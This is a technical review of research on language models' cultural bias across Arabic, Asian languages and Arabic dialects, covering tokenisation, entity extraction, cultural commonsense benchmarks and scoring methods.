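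Results are worse in other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages and six tasks. Relative to the normal score, scores fell on average by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting everything into single characters lowered Llama's scores by 41%. The losses were larger in languages whose words already take many tokens, so this technique is likely to work less well in Arabic.

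But Ghosh and Jyothi changed how the whole prompt was split into tokens, including the instruction. Changing how one name is split should do much less damage, and it could still help if single tokens are the problem. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that brief extra training on varied tokenisations made models less sensitive to these changes, even when all of that training was in English.

Splitting a word can also create a new ambiguity. *DeformAr* (2025), which analyses errors in Arabic name-marking, describes a model that failed to mark the first piece of the Arabic word for "Catalan" after the tokeniser had split it. This is only one example, but it shows why splitting words into more pieces isn't always better.

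**Changing the vocabulary before training** gives the clearest evidence about tokenisers. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of giving a string its own token without training a separate model for each one. A tokeniser adds strings to its vocabulary in order until the vocabulary is full, so the last strings added are very similar to the first ones left out. Any sudden difference in how a model treats the two groups should come from whether a string has its own token.

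Lesci and colleagues found that having its own token made a string more probable, by up to 17 times in models with fewer than 100 million parameters and about 2.7 times in models with 850 million. This makes it harder to blame single tokens for the blank-filling results, in which the most frequent Arab entities did worst, because a single token should have raised their probability. However, the study averaged over every occurrence of a string. Nearly all occurrences of a word like *jdydh* would mean "new", so a model could get better at predicting the adjective without getting better at recognising the village.

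*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) compared 14 matched models trained with different tokenisers and found that neither vocabulary size nor any other single feature of the tokeniser reliably predicted how well the models did.

Although the study included Persian, which uses a form of the Arabic script, its models were too weak in Persian to reveal problems with the script. They scored between 27% and 38% on a four-option reading test, where guessing gives 25%, and close to chance on two other tests. None of these tests is about names that double as ordinary words, where Naous and Xu's explanation predicts problems.

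### Would a fairer tokeniser help?

Foroutan and colleagues changed the merging step of BPE tokenisers to treat languages more equally. Ordinary BPE merges the most frequent pair of tokens in the whole sample, which favours languages with the most text. Their parity-aware version first finds the language whose text is currently the least compressed, meaning that it takes the most tokens for the same content, and then merges the most frequent pair in that language. After each merge, it checks again which language is least compressed.

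With 30 languages, this method cut inequality in token counts by 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007 on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. The researchers then trained models of 3 billion parameters with ordinary BPE and with a hybrid that makes half its merges by each method. On a set of standard tests in Arabic, the model with ordinary BPE averaged 38.2% and the one with the hybrid averaged 39.0%. The margin of error was about 3 points, so the fairer tokeniser made no detectable difference in Arabic.

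This kind of fairness lowers costs for users who pay by the token and allows longer texts. Distinguishing a village's name from an adjective is a different goal, and the two may conflict. Where the new method shortens text, it joins common strings into longer tokens, which could include ordinary words that are also place names. If Naous and Xu are right about single tokens, a language that gained many merges could end up with more names that models confuse with ordinary words.

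Making tokens follow the structure of Arabic words doesn't look like a sure fix either. Arabic forms many words by fitting a root, usually of three consonants, into a pattern, so related words share consonants that aren't always next to each other. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models and found that a tokeniser that respects word structure was neither necessary nor sufficient for producing correct word forms. Even a perfect analysis of *matrooha* into root and pattern wouldn't distinguish the town from the adjective.

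Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov (2025), in *AraToken*, fitted an existing small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a new Arabic tokeniser that standardises variant spellings and the treatment of vowel marks. Over 800 steps of further training, the model's loss (prediction error) on Arabic text fell from 8.28 to 2.43. Much of that fall is probably the model recovering from the change of tokeniser, and the paper reports no test on names. Standardising spellings could also remove the few marks that distinguish one word from another.

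Foroutan and colleagues' paired models would allow a more direct test, because they were built to differ only in the tokeniser. Running the same Arab place names through both would show whether changing the merges changes the errors. But these models are small and weak, with Arabic scores only 6 or 7 points above guessing, so they might miss Beirut as often as Djedida.

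## The same test in nine Asian languages

The explanations for Arabic's culture gap depend on features of Arabic, such as its lack of capital letters and its many names that are also adjectives, so languages without those features should give different results. In *Camellia*, Naous and colleagues tested four models on entities from six Asian cultures, in nine Asian languages and in English. As with Arabic, the gaps between cultures were mostly smaller in English. But in most of the Asian languages, the models did better on local entities than on Western ones.

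### Building nine versions

The dataset has 19,530 entities and 2,173 texts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati, all with English versions. The entities are authors, dishes, drinks, first names, locations and sports clubs. Urdu represents Pakistani culture, and the last four languages share one list of Indian entities.

The researchers collected entities from Wikidata and web pages, as in the Arabic-only test, but had to adapt the method to each language. Most of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean first names on Wikidata were out of date, so they used government statistics for China and Korea and a popular name generator for Japan. Wikidata had only 24 Indian dishes in Malayalam. Pakistan had 840 entities in total, including 11 drinks and 17 clubs, while Korea had 4,436.

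The test uses the same 3,709 Western entities in all nine languages, so the Japanese and Urdu scores on them cover the same names. Many of these names had no version in the smaller languages, so annotators wrote one by hand. Some of these spellings may rarely appear in ordinary Urdu or Gujarati text, which would make the Western entities harder to recognise in those languages.

The four models are Llama-3.3-70b, Qwen2.5-72b, Aya-expanse-32b and Gemma-3-27b. Naous and Xu also tested the Llama model in Arabic. All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's models would probably score higher.

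### Local sentences and neutral ones

For sentences that only a local entity fits, the average Cultural Bias Score (how often a model rates the Western entity as more likely) was mostly between 30% and 40%. The researchers had expected 0% to 5% from a model that used the context well. Scores varied widely by entity type and language, from about 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75% for authors in Vietnamese and Japanese.

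The expected score is too strict for some sentences. One Chinese example describes a classic dish from Changsha that smells bad but tastes good, which points to stinky tofu. The score depends on the whole lists, so a model that ranked stinky tofu first and the other dishes in random order would still score close to 50%.

The comparison with neutral sentences is more informative. Scores were higher on the neutral sentences, but usually only a little, so mentioning the local culture had a small effect. In Arabic, the word for "Arab" sometimes came after the blank, where a generative model would not receive it. This problem doesn't arise in the seven Chinese examples the paper prints, because each has a Chinese cue before the blank.

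Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest bias scores in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Llama did better than Qwen in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. The researchers suggest that Alibaba had more culturally relevant training text for East Asia. They also found that a model tended to do better in a language if more of the model's tokens contained characters from that language's script. These explanations are hard to separate, since a developer with more Japanese text will usually also build a tokeniser with more Japanese tokens.

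Qwen's lead almost disappeared when models had to find an entity in a text. It found 95.5% of the Chinese entities in Chinese texts, compared with Llama's 94.8%, and found slightly fewer local entities than Llama in Japanese and Korean texts.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them

The Arabic and Asian tests score long names differently. In the Arabic-only test, Naous and colleagues averaged the probabilities of a name's tokens, which can rank a long name above a more likely short one. *Camellia* multiplies them instead. The product is easier to defend because it is the probability that the model writes the whole name, but every extra token lowers it, which penalises names that a tokeniser splits into many pieces.

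This may explain why the two datasets disagree about English, where bias scores rose to between 40% and 70% in *Camellia* but fell in the Arabic study. A Chinese person's first name is usually one or two characters, while "Michael" takes several in Chinese. In English, "Michael" is probably a single token and many romanised Chinese names are not. Multiplying would therefore favour the local names in Chinese and the Western ones in English, and averaging would do the reverse. *Camellia* instead suggests that models saw too little English text about Asian entities. Scoring the same dataset both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring method.

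Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, reused both datasets with a further correction. They also multiply token probabilities (by adding their logarithms), but then subtract the score that the name gets with no sentence before it:

$$s(e\mid c)=\log P(e\mid c)-\log P(e)$$

Here $e$ is the entity and $c$ is the sentence up to the blank. The subtraction removes much of the advantage that short or common names have everywhere. These are the resulting bias scores for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B:

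| Language | Sentences that only a local entity fits | Neutral sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 47.0 | 49.4 | 2.4 |
| Japanese | 36.1 | 42.7 | 6.6 |
| Arabic | 37.5 | 41.9 | 4.4 |
| Hindi | 32.2 | 41.0 | 8.8 |
| Vietnamese | 12.8 | 19.7 | 6.9 |

With this scoring, the model favoured local names even in neutral sentences, though only barely in Korean. Whether a model appears to prefer Western names therefore depends partly on how researchers score it. The finding that context has a weak effect depends less on the scoring method, since the local cue still moved the score by less than 9 points in every language.

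A model can also score low without using the context. When Lee and colleagues applied BiasEdit, an existing method for removing social stereotypes, the Korean score fell from 47.0 to 20.8. But the score in neutral sentences also fell, to 21.8, so the model favoured Korean names almost equally in both kinds of sentence.

Their own method trains a model on the same pair of names in two sentences. It rewards the model for preferring the local name where the sentence calls for it and for scoring both names equally where it doesn't. Across four models and ten languages, this lowered the average bias score from 43 to 24 and kept the neutral score at about 50. They trained and tested on the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of text.

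### Sentiment depends on the model

The researchers also repeated the sentiment test. In Arabic, nearly all models had more often mistaken sentences with an Arab entity for negative ones. In the Asian languages, Llama and Gemma tended to make this mistake more often with Western entities. Qwen and Aya more often mistook sentences with Asian entities for positive ones, particularly in Indian languages.

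The paper's introduction describes these as opposite trends, but both favour the local entities. All four models classified the same sentences, so the differences between them must come from the models, probably from their training data. The language also matters, since Llama became more positive about local entities in English.

### The culture gap changes direction

For extraction, the researchers put 50 random local entities and 50 Western ones into each text, usually with 8 to 10 texts per entity type.

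*Camellia* reports accuracy on Asian entities minus accuracy on Western ones, the reverse of the Arabic study. (One table's caption could suggest otherwise, but the accuracies settle it.) With the signs reversed to give the culture gap, a positive number means that the model did better on Western entities:

| Language | Llama, local | Llama, English | Qwen, local | Qwen, English | Aya, local | Aya, English | Gemma, local | Gemma, English |
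|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +1.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +2.8 | −2.8 | +5.8 | +1.4 | +5.6 |
| Japanese | −7.6 | −2.7 | −18.9 | −4.5 | −8.8 | +0.7 | −16.4 | +3.2 |
| Korean | −9.7 | −0.7 | −16.5 | +2.5 | −13.9 | −1.4 | −7.9 | −2.5 |
| Vietnamese | +13.5 | −2.0 | +14.3 | +3.6 | −2.8 | +1.9 | −4.2 | −1.7 |
| Urdu | +4.7 | −10.5 | +5.0 | −12.2 | −0.1 | −4.5 | −21.1 | −4.5 |
| Hindi | −10.1 | −6.7 | −3.6 | −10.7 | −11.5 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −3.3 |
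| Malayalam | −13.2 | as Hindi | −4.2 | as Hindi | −10.9 | as Hindi | −9.0 | as Hindi |
| Marathi | −11.1 | as Hindi | −1.7 | as Hindi | −12.6 | as Hindi | −3.5 | as Hindi |
| Gujarati | −14.4 | as Hindi | −6.0 | as Hindi | −12.9 | as Hindi | −6.5 | as Hindi |

In the Asian languages, 30 of the 36 gaps favour the local entities. Most of the exceptions are Llama and Qwen in Vietnamese and Urdu. Only 11 of the 36 gaps are at least 12 points, although the researchers describe gaps of 12 to 20 points as typical.

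English narrowed the gap in 17 of the 24 cases where both versions exist. The average gap in those cases, regardless of direction, fell from 8.5 points to 4.0.

### Who gains from English

Which entities English helped differs by language, as the average accuracy of the four models shows:

| Language | Local entities, local language | Local entities, English | Language gap | Western entities, local language | Western entities, English |
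|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92.2 | 86.3 | −5.9 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Japanese | 87.2 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 86.3 |
| Korean | 92.1 | 92.4 | +0.3 | 80.1 | 91.9 |
| Vietnamese | 79.7 | 91.0 | +11.3 | 84.9 | 91.4 |
| Urdu | 72.9 | 99.1 | +26.3 | 70.0 | 91.2 |
| Hindi | 84.5 | 97.4 | +12.9 | 76.5 | 91.9 |
| Marathi | 77.9 | 97.4 | +19.5 | 70.7 | 91.9 |
| Gujarati | 72.4 | 97.4 | +25.0 | 62.4 | 91.9 |
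| Malayalam | 63.8 | 97.4 | +33.6 | 54.5 | 91.9 |

For Japanese and Korean, switching to English made no difference on average to accuracy on local entities, but it raised accuracy on Western entities by about 12 points, which almost closed the gap between the two. Translating Korean posts into English would therefore not help someone search them for Korean dishes, despite the smaller gap, whereas translating Urdu or Malayalam posts would help a lot with the same kind of search.

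Weak skill in the language is the simplest explanation for this pattern. The four Indian versions use the same entities and texts, but Llama found 95% of the Indian entities in Hindi and 76% in Malayalam. Qwen found 70% in Hindi and only 49% in Marathi, which uses the same script. Translation may have added to the difficulty, because the researchers collected the Indian texts in four languages and translated each into the other three through English.

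It is less clear why models did so badly on Western entities in Japanese and Korean. Both languages write "lasagna" in their own script, which may make it harder for models to recognise. Models could also have answered the English instruction in Latin letters, as may have happened in Arabic, and failed the exact-match rule. This seems more likely for Western names because their English spellings are so common.

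The Vietnamese results give some support to both ideas. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and usually keeps the original spelling of Western names, and Llama and Qwen found Western entities about as often in Vietnamese as in English. But Aya did 19 points worse on them in Vietnamese than in English. The Chinese results also fit poorly, because Western names in Chinese are also written in the local script, yet Llama found 96% of them.

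### Pakistani and Chinese entities

The gap between Western and Pakistani entities grew from about 5 points in Urdu to 10.5 points in English for Llama and 12.2 for Qwen. Both models found a larger share of the Western entities in Urdu and of the Pakistani ones in English. In English, Llama found 99.7% of the Pakistani entities and 89% of the Western ones, and Qwen found 99.8% and 88%.

Sport may be part of the reason. The researchers collected cricket clubs for Pakistan and India and football clubs for the other countries, but used the same list of Western clubs for every country. If that list is mostly football clubs, many of the Western names would be out of place in posts about cricket. Clubs are one of six entity types, so errors on them could lower overall accuracy on Western entities by more than 10 points. India has the next largest gaps in English for Llama and Qwen, which fits this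 explanation, but the published extraction results are averaged over all six types and can't confirm it.

The Pakistani results are also based on a small list of names. It had only 11 drinks and 17 clubs to fill 50 places per text, so the same few names must have appeared repeatedly.

In Chinese, the gaps between Western and Chinese entities were under 3 points, but in English three of the four models favoured Western entities by 3 to 6 points. All four models also found fewer Chinese entities in English than in Chinese. The translated texts seem to have been somewhat harder in general, since average accuracy on Western entities fell by about 2 points, but accuracy on Chinese entities fell by about 4 points more. Romanised spelling might explain some of this extra drop, because many different Chinese words are spelled the same without tone marks.

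### Testing the Arabic explanations

Llama-3.3-70b took the extraction test in both studies, so its Arabic results can be set beside the others. These are the changes in its accuracy, in points, when the text was in the local language instead of English:

| Language | Local entities | Western entities |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | −24.2 | −9.0 |
| Arabic | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Vietnamese | −16.9 | −1.4 |
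| Hindi | −2.9 | −6.2 |
| Japanese | −1.0 | −5.8 |
| Korean | −0.6 | −9.6 |
| Chinese | +3.4 | +5.0 |

The comparison is rough because the texts differ and the Arabic test includes places of worship. The Arab locations may also have been harder, since they include villages and neighbourhoods, while the Asian ones are cities from Wikidata.

Capital letters can't be the main factor. Llama and Qwen had their largest gaps in favour of Western entities in Vietnamese, even though it has capital letters. Most gaps in the other eight languages, which have no capitals, favour the local entities.

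**Double meanings** clearly cause errors outside Arabic. *When a Name Is Not a Name* (Shuvo, 2026) tested models on 1,516 Bangla sentences that use the same word twice with different meanings, one of which is often a person's name. Maya, for example, is both a girl's name and a word for affectionate compassion. Without worked examples, small open models chose the other meaning instead of the name at least 62% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 16% of the time. These sentences are unusually tricky, and Shuvo did not compare Bangla names with Western ones.

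Hindi also has many names with double meanings, such as Asha, which means "hope". Yet all four models did better on Indian entities than on Western ones in Hindi, so double meanings alone are not enough to make models do worse on local entities. They may still lower accuracy on some Indian names while something else lowers accuracy on Western names by more.

The evidence for **shared script** as an explanation is mixed. Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, and Llama and Qwen lost more accuracy on Pakistani entities than on Western ones when the text changed from English to Urdu. Both models show the same pattern in Vietnamese, which shares the Latin alphabet with much larger languages. But neither Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, nor Marathi, which shares its script with Hindi, shows a gap in favour of Western entities.

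The biggest problem with explaining the results by language alone is that models differ within the same language. In Urdu, Gemma did 21 points better on Pakistani entities than on Western ones, Aya did equally well on both, and Llama and Qwen did about 5 points worse on the Pakistani ones. All four models were tested on entities from the same lists, placed in the same texts, so features of Urdu can matter only in combination with how each company built its model.

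The effect of **tokenisation** remains largely untested here, because the researchers compared script coverage with the bias score but didn't publish extraction accuracy by the number of tokens in a name. Naous and Xu found that Arab place names were hardest to extract when they took a single token. Llama's tokeniser has almost no tokens for the Malayalam script, so it must split Malayalam names into many pieces, yet Llama still found far fewer Indian entities in Malayalam than in Hindi. Splitting names evidently doesn't make up for weak skill in a language.

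A dictionary check like the one for Arabic place names would be a better test. Researchers could mark which Pakistani, Indian and Vietnamese entities are also ordinary words, then compare each model's accuracy on those and on the rest. If double meanings matter as they seem to in Arabic, models should be less accurate on the marked entities, even in languages where their accuracy is higher on local entities overall.

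## Questions about Arab customs in Standard Arabic, dialect and English

Some tests ask about Arab customs, such as what Egyptians put on koshari, rather than asking a model to find the dish's name in a text. For these tests, it isn't obvious which form of Arabic to compare with English. Arab countries share Modern Standard Arabic, which is used in news, schoolbooks and official letters, but people speak a dialect at home, and Moroccan dialect is very different from Syrian. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri et al., 2026) points out that most speakers pass on their culture in dialect. A model could therefore answer questions about Arab customs well in Standard Arabic but poorly when someone writes in dialect.

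### Arabic questions with English instructions

In *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture*, Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues (2025) built ArabCulture, a set of 3,482 questions in Standard Arabic about daily life in 13 countries. They hired two native speakers per country, who had lived there for at least ten years and whose parents came from there. Each wrote short openings with three possible next sentences, which all had to make sense, though only one could fit the country's customs. In one example, Asmaa is making koshari for lunch in Egypt, and she adds either hot sauce and tomato sauce (the right answer), taro or peas. The second worker from each country then answered the first one's questions, and the researchers dropped any the second got wrong.

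The models received instructions in either English or Arabic, but the questions and answers were always in Arabic. The English condition therefore mixes two languages, as Naous and Xu's extraction test did for most models.

The researchers also used two answer formats. In multiple choice, the model picked a letter. In completion, its answer was whichever ending it gave the highest probability after the opening. These are the accuracies, in percent, when the prompt named no country. The averages are calculated from the published scores. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

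| Model | Multiple choice, English instruction | Multiple choice, Arabic instruction | Completion, English instruction | Completion, Arabic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 open multilingual models, average | 54.5 | 47.3 | 34.3 | 33.8 |
| 10 Arabic-centred models, average | 54.6 | 51.6 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 88.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72b (multilingual) | 80.1 | 61.5 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
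| Llama-3.3-70b (multilingual) | 75.4 | 78.4 | 39.9 | 39.0 |
| Gemma-2-27b (multilingual) | 61.6 | 34.4 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| AceGPT-v2-70b (Arabic-centred) | 61.9 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| JAIS-v3-30b (Arabic-centred) | 60.1 | 35.2 | 33.3 | 34.0 |

MBZUAI's *Measuring cultural commonsense in the Arabic-speaking world with a new benchmark* (2025) reports that English instructions raised multiple-choice accuracy by about 7 points on average for the multilingual models and 3 points for the Arabic-centred ones. Sadallah and colleagues suspect that this is because developers mostly use English examples when they train models to follow instructions. The researchers never put the questions themselves in English, so the results don't show whether models do better when asked about Arab customs in English.

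The advantage also doesn't hold for every model. Llama-3.3 and AceGPT did better with Arabic instructions. GPT-4o did equally well with both, but scored slightly higher with Arabic instructions when the prompt named the region (91.9% against 89.6%).

Some of the largest differences probably have little to do with culture. Several unrelated models scored exactly 34.3% in multiple choice, which would happen if they all chose the same letter for every question. When the instructions were in Arabic, the answers were labeled with Arabic letters instead of A, B and C, so a model that couldn't use those labels would fail even if it knew every custom. With Arabic instructions, JAIS got about 40% right by choosing a letter, but 72% on a sample of 200 questions when the researchers had it write out and explain its answers.

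In the completion format, the language of the instruction changed accuracy by no more than 2.5 points for any of the 30 open models in the averages. This small change fits the explanation that the letters cause much of the difference. But most completion scores are so close to chance that this format might miss a real effect. Qwen2.5-32b got 75% in multiple choice and 38% in completion on the same questions, so the answer format can matter far more than the language of the instruction.

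Results also differed by country, and with English instructions GPT-4o got at least 98% of the Jordanian questions right but only 76% to 81% of the Tunisian ones. Annotators judged only 6% of the Jordanian questions to be about customs particular to Jordan, so the high score doesn't show that GPT-4o knows Jordan especially well. Of the Egyptian questions, 74% were country-specific, and GPT-4o got 87% of those right, compared with 97% of the rest.

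### What dialect costs on general knowledge

ArabCulture can't show what happens when the question itself changes language. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, tested this with 3,135 English multiple-choice questions, which native and near-native speakers translated by hand into five dialects. The set also includes a Standard Arabic version. These are the average scores of 19 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters:

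| Language of the question | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 62.8 |
| Standard Arabic | 51.9 |
| Emirati | 49.8 |
| Egyptian | 48.9 |
| Saudi | 48.2 |
| Syrian | 46.6 |
| Moroccan | 45.0 |

The questions cover 32 subjects, such as astronomy, marketing and US history. They test how well a model can use its general knowledge in each kind of Arabic rather than its knowledge of Arab customs. Scores fell by 10.9 points from English to Standard Arabic, and by another 4.2 on average from Standard Arabic to dialect.

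Moroccan shares the fewest words with Standard Arabic in this dataset, which may be why it came last. But shared vocabulary can't explain the whole order, because Saudi shares the most and still scored below Emirati and Egyptian.

Part of the drop from English to Standard Arabic may come from the translation. When Altakrori and colleagues used Google Translate to turn the Standard Arabic questions back into English, the models averaged 57.2%, about halfway between their Standard Arabic and original English scores. Weak Arabic can't explain the remaining 5.6-point gap from the original English score, because these questions were also in English. Translating twice probably damaged some questions, and the original English ones may also have been in the models' training data.

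Translating the dialect questions into English raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average. Qwen3-4B gained 27 points and Mistral-7B gained 18, while the other 17 models gained an average of 3.6. Translating the question first can therefore help a small model with poor Arabic a lot. Telling the models which dialect they were reading lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

The gaps are smaller in JAIS-2-70b, a larger Arabic-centred model that the researchers added later. It scored 76.2% in English, 70.7% in Standard Arabic and 67.2% on average in dialect.

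### The same customs in conversation

The best evidence on dialect in questions about customs comes from ArabCulture-Dialogue, which Al Kautsar and colleagues made by turning the ArabCulture questions into conversations of about six turns. A GPT model wrote the first drafts in Standard Arabic, and two native speakers from each country then revised them and translated them into the local dialect. The dataset has 3,471 conversations, each in both Standard Arabic and dialect, with three possible replies, one of which fits the country's customs. All the instructions were in English.

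The models took the test with and without the name of the region and country:

| Model | Standard Arabic (%) | Dialect (%) | Standard Arabic, country named (%) | Dialect, country named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
| Ten models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, average | 55.0 | 51.2 | 59.6 | 54.8 |
| Hala-9b | 77.9 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 76.3 |
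| Fanar-1-9b | 39.1 | 35.0 | 61.8 | 53.4 |
| JAIS-7b-chat | 55.4 | 49.8 | 53.1 | 46.9 |

The small models scored about 4 points lower in dialect, close to the drop Altakrori and colleagues found for general knowledge. Both versions cover the same customs, so the drop must come from difficulty reading dialect rather than a lack of knowledge about the customs. GPT-5 and Gemini lost almost nothing.

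Naming the country in the prompt raised the small models' average by 4.6 points in Standard Arabic and 3.6 in dialect, but Fanar accounts for about half of both gains. Its 23-point gain in Standard Arabic is hard to explain by the country's name, and the longer prompt may have helped it use the answer format. JAIS-7b did worse when the prompt named the country.

GPT-5 and Gemini gained about a point in Standard Arabic and nothing in dialect. A dialect shows roughly where its speakers come from, so the place name may have added no information. The difference is too small to be sure.

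Replying in dialect is harder for models than understanding it. When Al Kautsar and colleagues had models continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, a language-identification program recognised that dialect in 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's. The program is imperfect, since it correctly identified only about three quarters of the two models' Standard Arabic replies. Still, MBZUAI reports that a model can recognise the customs of an Emirati wedding and then reply in a way that sounds Saudi.

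### Two dialects of Egyptian Arabic

ArabCulture-Dialogue has one dialect per country, although people in the same country can speak quite differently. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared the prestigious dialect of Cairo with Sa'idi, the second most widely spoken dialect in Egypt, which many Egyptians stereotype as rural and uneducated. They took questions from three Arabic exam-style tests and swapped only grammatical features, such as the marker for the future tense, between the two dialects. Like Altakrori and colleagues' questions, these mostly test general knowledge.

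When the researchers changed one feature, three small models scored between 1.7 points lower and 0.1 points higher in Sa'idi than in Cairene. When they changed two or more, the models scored 0.8 to 3.9 points lower. The difference between dialects within one country can therefore be almost as large as the average difference between Standard Arabic and dialect. It could be larger in real Sa'idi, because the researchers did not change the vocabulary.

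Eida and colleagues also report much bigger drops, but the overall difference of 2 to 4 points is a better measure of how much Sa'idi speakers lose. NileChat-4B, a model with extra training on Egyptian Arabic, got about 35% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene wrong in Sa'idi. It also got 31% to 33% of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi wrong in Cairene (with two or more features changed in both cases). Accuracy on questions that a model has already answered correctly can only stay the same or fall, and a model that sometimes guesses will change many answers after any rewording.

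A separate experiment gives clearer evidence of a preference for Cairene. The researchers took sentences from a collection of real Sa'idi speech and changed a feature, usually only one, to its Cairene form. Four of the five models they tested gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, even though the Cairene form was out of place in the sentence. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8b, did so about 50% of the time.

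### Twelve examples from one country

If models know less about some Arab countries than others, examples from a well-covered country might help with its neighbours. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, gave four models 12 ArabCulture examples from a single country and tested them on held-out questions from all 13. They either put the examples in the prompt or used them for training with a method called DITTO, which repeatedly teaches the model to prefer the human-written examples to its own output. These are the average changes in multiple-choice accuracy, in points, over the 13 possible source countries:

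| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Examples in the prompt | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7b (multilingual) | 51.7 | +17.7 | +17.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b (multilingual) | 34.6 | +3.6 | +22.8 |
| ALLaM-7b (Arabic-centred) | 69.9 | −14.9 | +0.1 |
| SILMA-9b (Arabic-centred) | 70.8 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

A control experiment by Almheiri and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that cultural knowledge transfers between Arab countries. Qwen scored between 69% and 71% on the Arab questions when the prompt included 12 examples about life in the United States or in two regions of Indonesia, Aceh and Papua, compared with an average of 69% when the examples were Arab. Examples about American customs can't teach a model what Syrians eat at lunch, so Qwen probably learned from them how to take the test.

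Gemma's results support the same conclusion. Before seeing any examples, it scored about what a model would get by always choosing the same letter. DITTO raised its score to 57%. But in Sadallah and colleagues' test, Gemma had already scored 59% without examples, just by receiving its instruction in English.

The completion format has no answer letters, so it should show more clearly whether the models learned anything about culture. Examples in the prompt raised completion accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In both models that the researchers tested with Arab and American examples, the Arab ones did better by about 1 point. With DITTO, the American examples did better, by 1 point in Qwen and 4 in ALLaM. The 12 examples transferred very little knowledge, if any, between Arab countries.

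Across all models, methods and formats, examples from Syria helped most (5.0 points) and those from Yemen helped least (1.6). The distance between capitals didn't consistently predict the gains.

### No clean comparison of Arabic and English

A clean comparison would ask recent models the same questions about Arab customs in Arabic and in English, with the instruction and answers in the same language as the question. No published study seems to do all of this. *CARE* (Guo et al., 2025) compared both languages but predates the newest models.

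Bhatti and Alam (2025), in *Beyond MCQ*, have suitable questions, taken from a Standard Arabic test about the culture of all 22 Arab countries. They used GPT-4.1 to translate the test into English and four regional dialects. They also turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones, on which the models did worse, especially in dialect. But the instructions were always in English, so the Arabic prompts mix two languages. The models tested also included GPT-4.1 itself and GPT-5, which might do better on GPT-4.1's translations than on a person's.

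*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. The researchers wrote 100 question templates and had native speakers fill them in for 20 countries, including Egypt, Tunisia, Yemen and Morocco. The person who wrote each question in English also translated it into the local language or dialect, and three other native speakers checked the translation by answering the question. The researchers then tested 21 models on both the English and translated versions.

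On multiple-choice questions, the strongest models, which reason before they answer, were 1.3 points more accurate in English than in the local language. For open models the gap was 6.8 points. If Arabic follows this pattern, the choice of language hardly matters with a top model, and English is the safer choice with an open one. But these averages cover 20 languages and dialects, from Italian to Zulu, and Arabic could differ.

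The way Elsetohy and colleagues wrote the questions may also favour English. The English version came first, and a GPT model corrected its spelling and grammar, while the local version stayed as the translator wrote it. *Macaron* has no Standard Arabic version, so it can't show whether an Egyptian would get better answers by writing in Standard Arabic or in dialect. With only about 100 question pairs per country, one different answer changes a country's score by about one percentage point.

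The ArabCulture-Dialogue conversations could fill most of this gap, because they already exist in Standard Arabic and 13 dialects. Someone would need to translate them into English, write the instructions in the language of each version, and name the country every time, because an English translation removes the clue to the country that a dialect gives. GPT-5 already scores about 95% in Arabic, so English could improve on that by 5 points at most. There is slightly more room for improvement on questions about customs particular to one country, where GPT-5 got 91% right in Standard Arabic, and there would probably be more still on open questions.

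## Studies of many countries that reach opposite answers

In *Macaron*, models did slightly better in English than in the local language, on average over 20 countries. Other multi-country studies have found that models do much better in the local language, much better in English, or show no overall difference. The results differ partly because the researchers wrote, translated and scored their questions in different ways.

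### Results that favour the local language

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early large comparison. It used everyday questions, such as which sports team is most popular, and had people in 16 countries and regions answer them. Models did better in the local language if it had a moderate or large amount of text available for training. Otherwise, they did better in English. The models tested are now old, but later studies still reuse the questions.

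In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 500 of these questions for each of seven places: the United States, China, Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Iran and West Java, where many people speak Sundanese. Each question names the place, and the model gives a short answer in its own words. *BLEnD* already had English versions of the questions about the six places outside the United States, and GPT-4o translated the American questions into the six other languages. They tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models.

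On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesia. Greater skill in those languages can't be the reason, because three of the models scored 9 to 15 points lower in Chinese and Indonesian than in English on translated exam questions.

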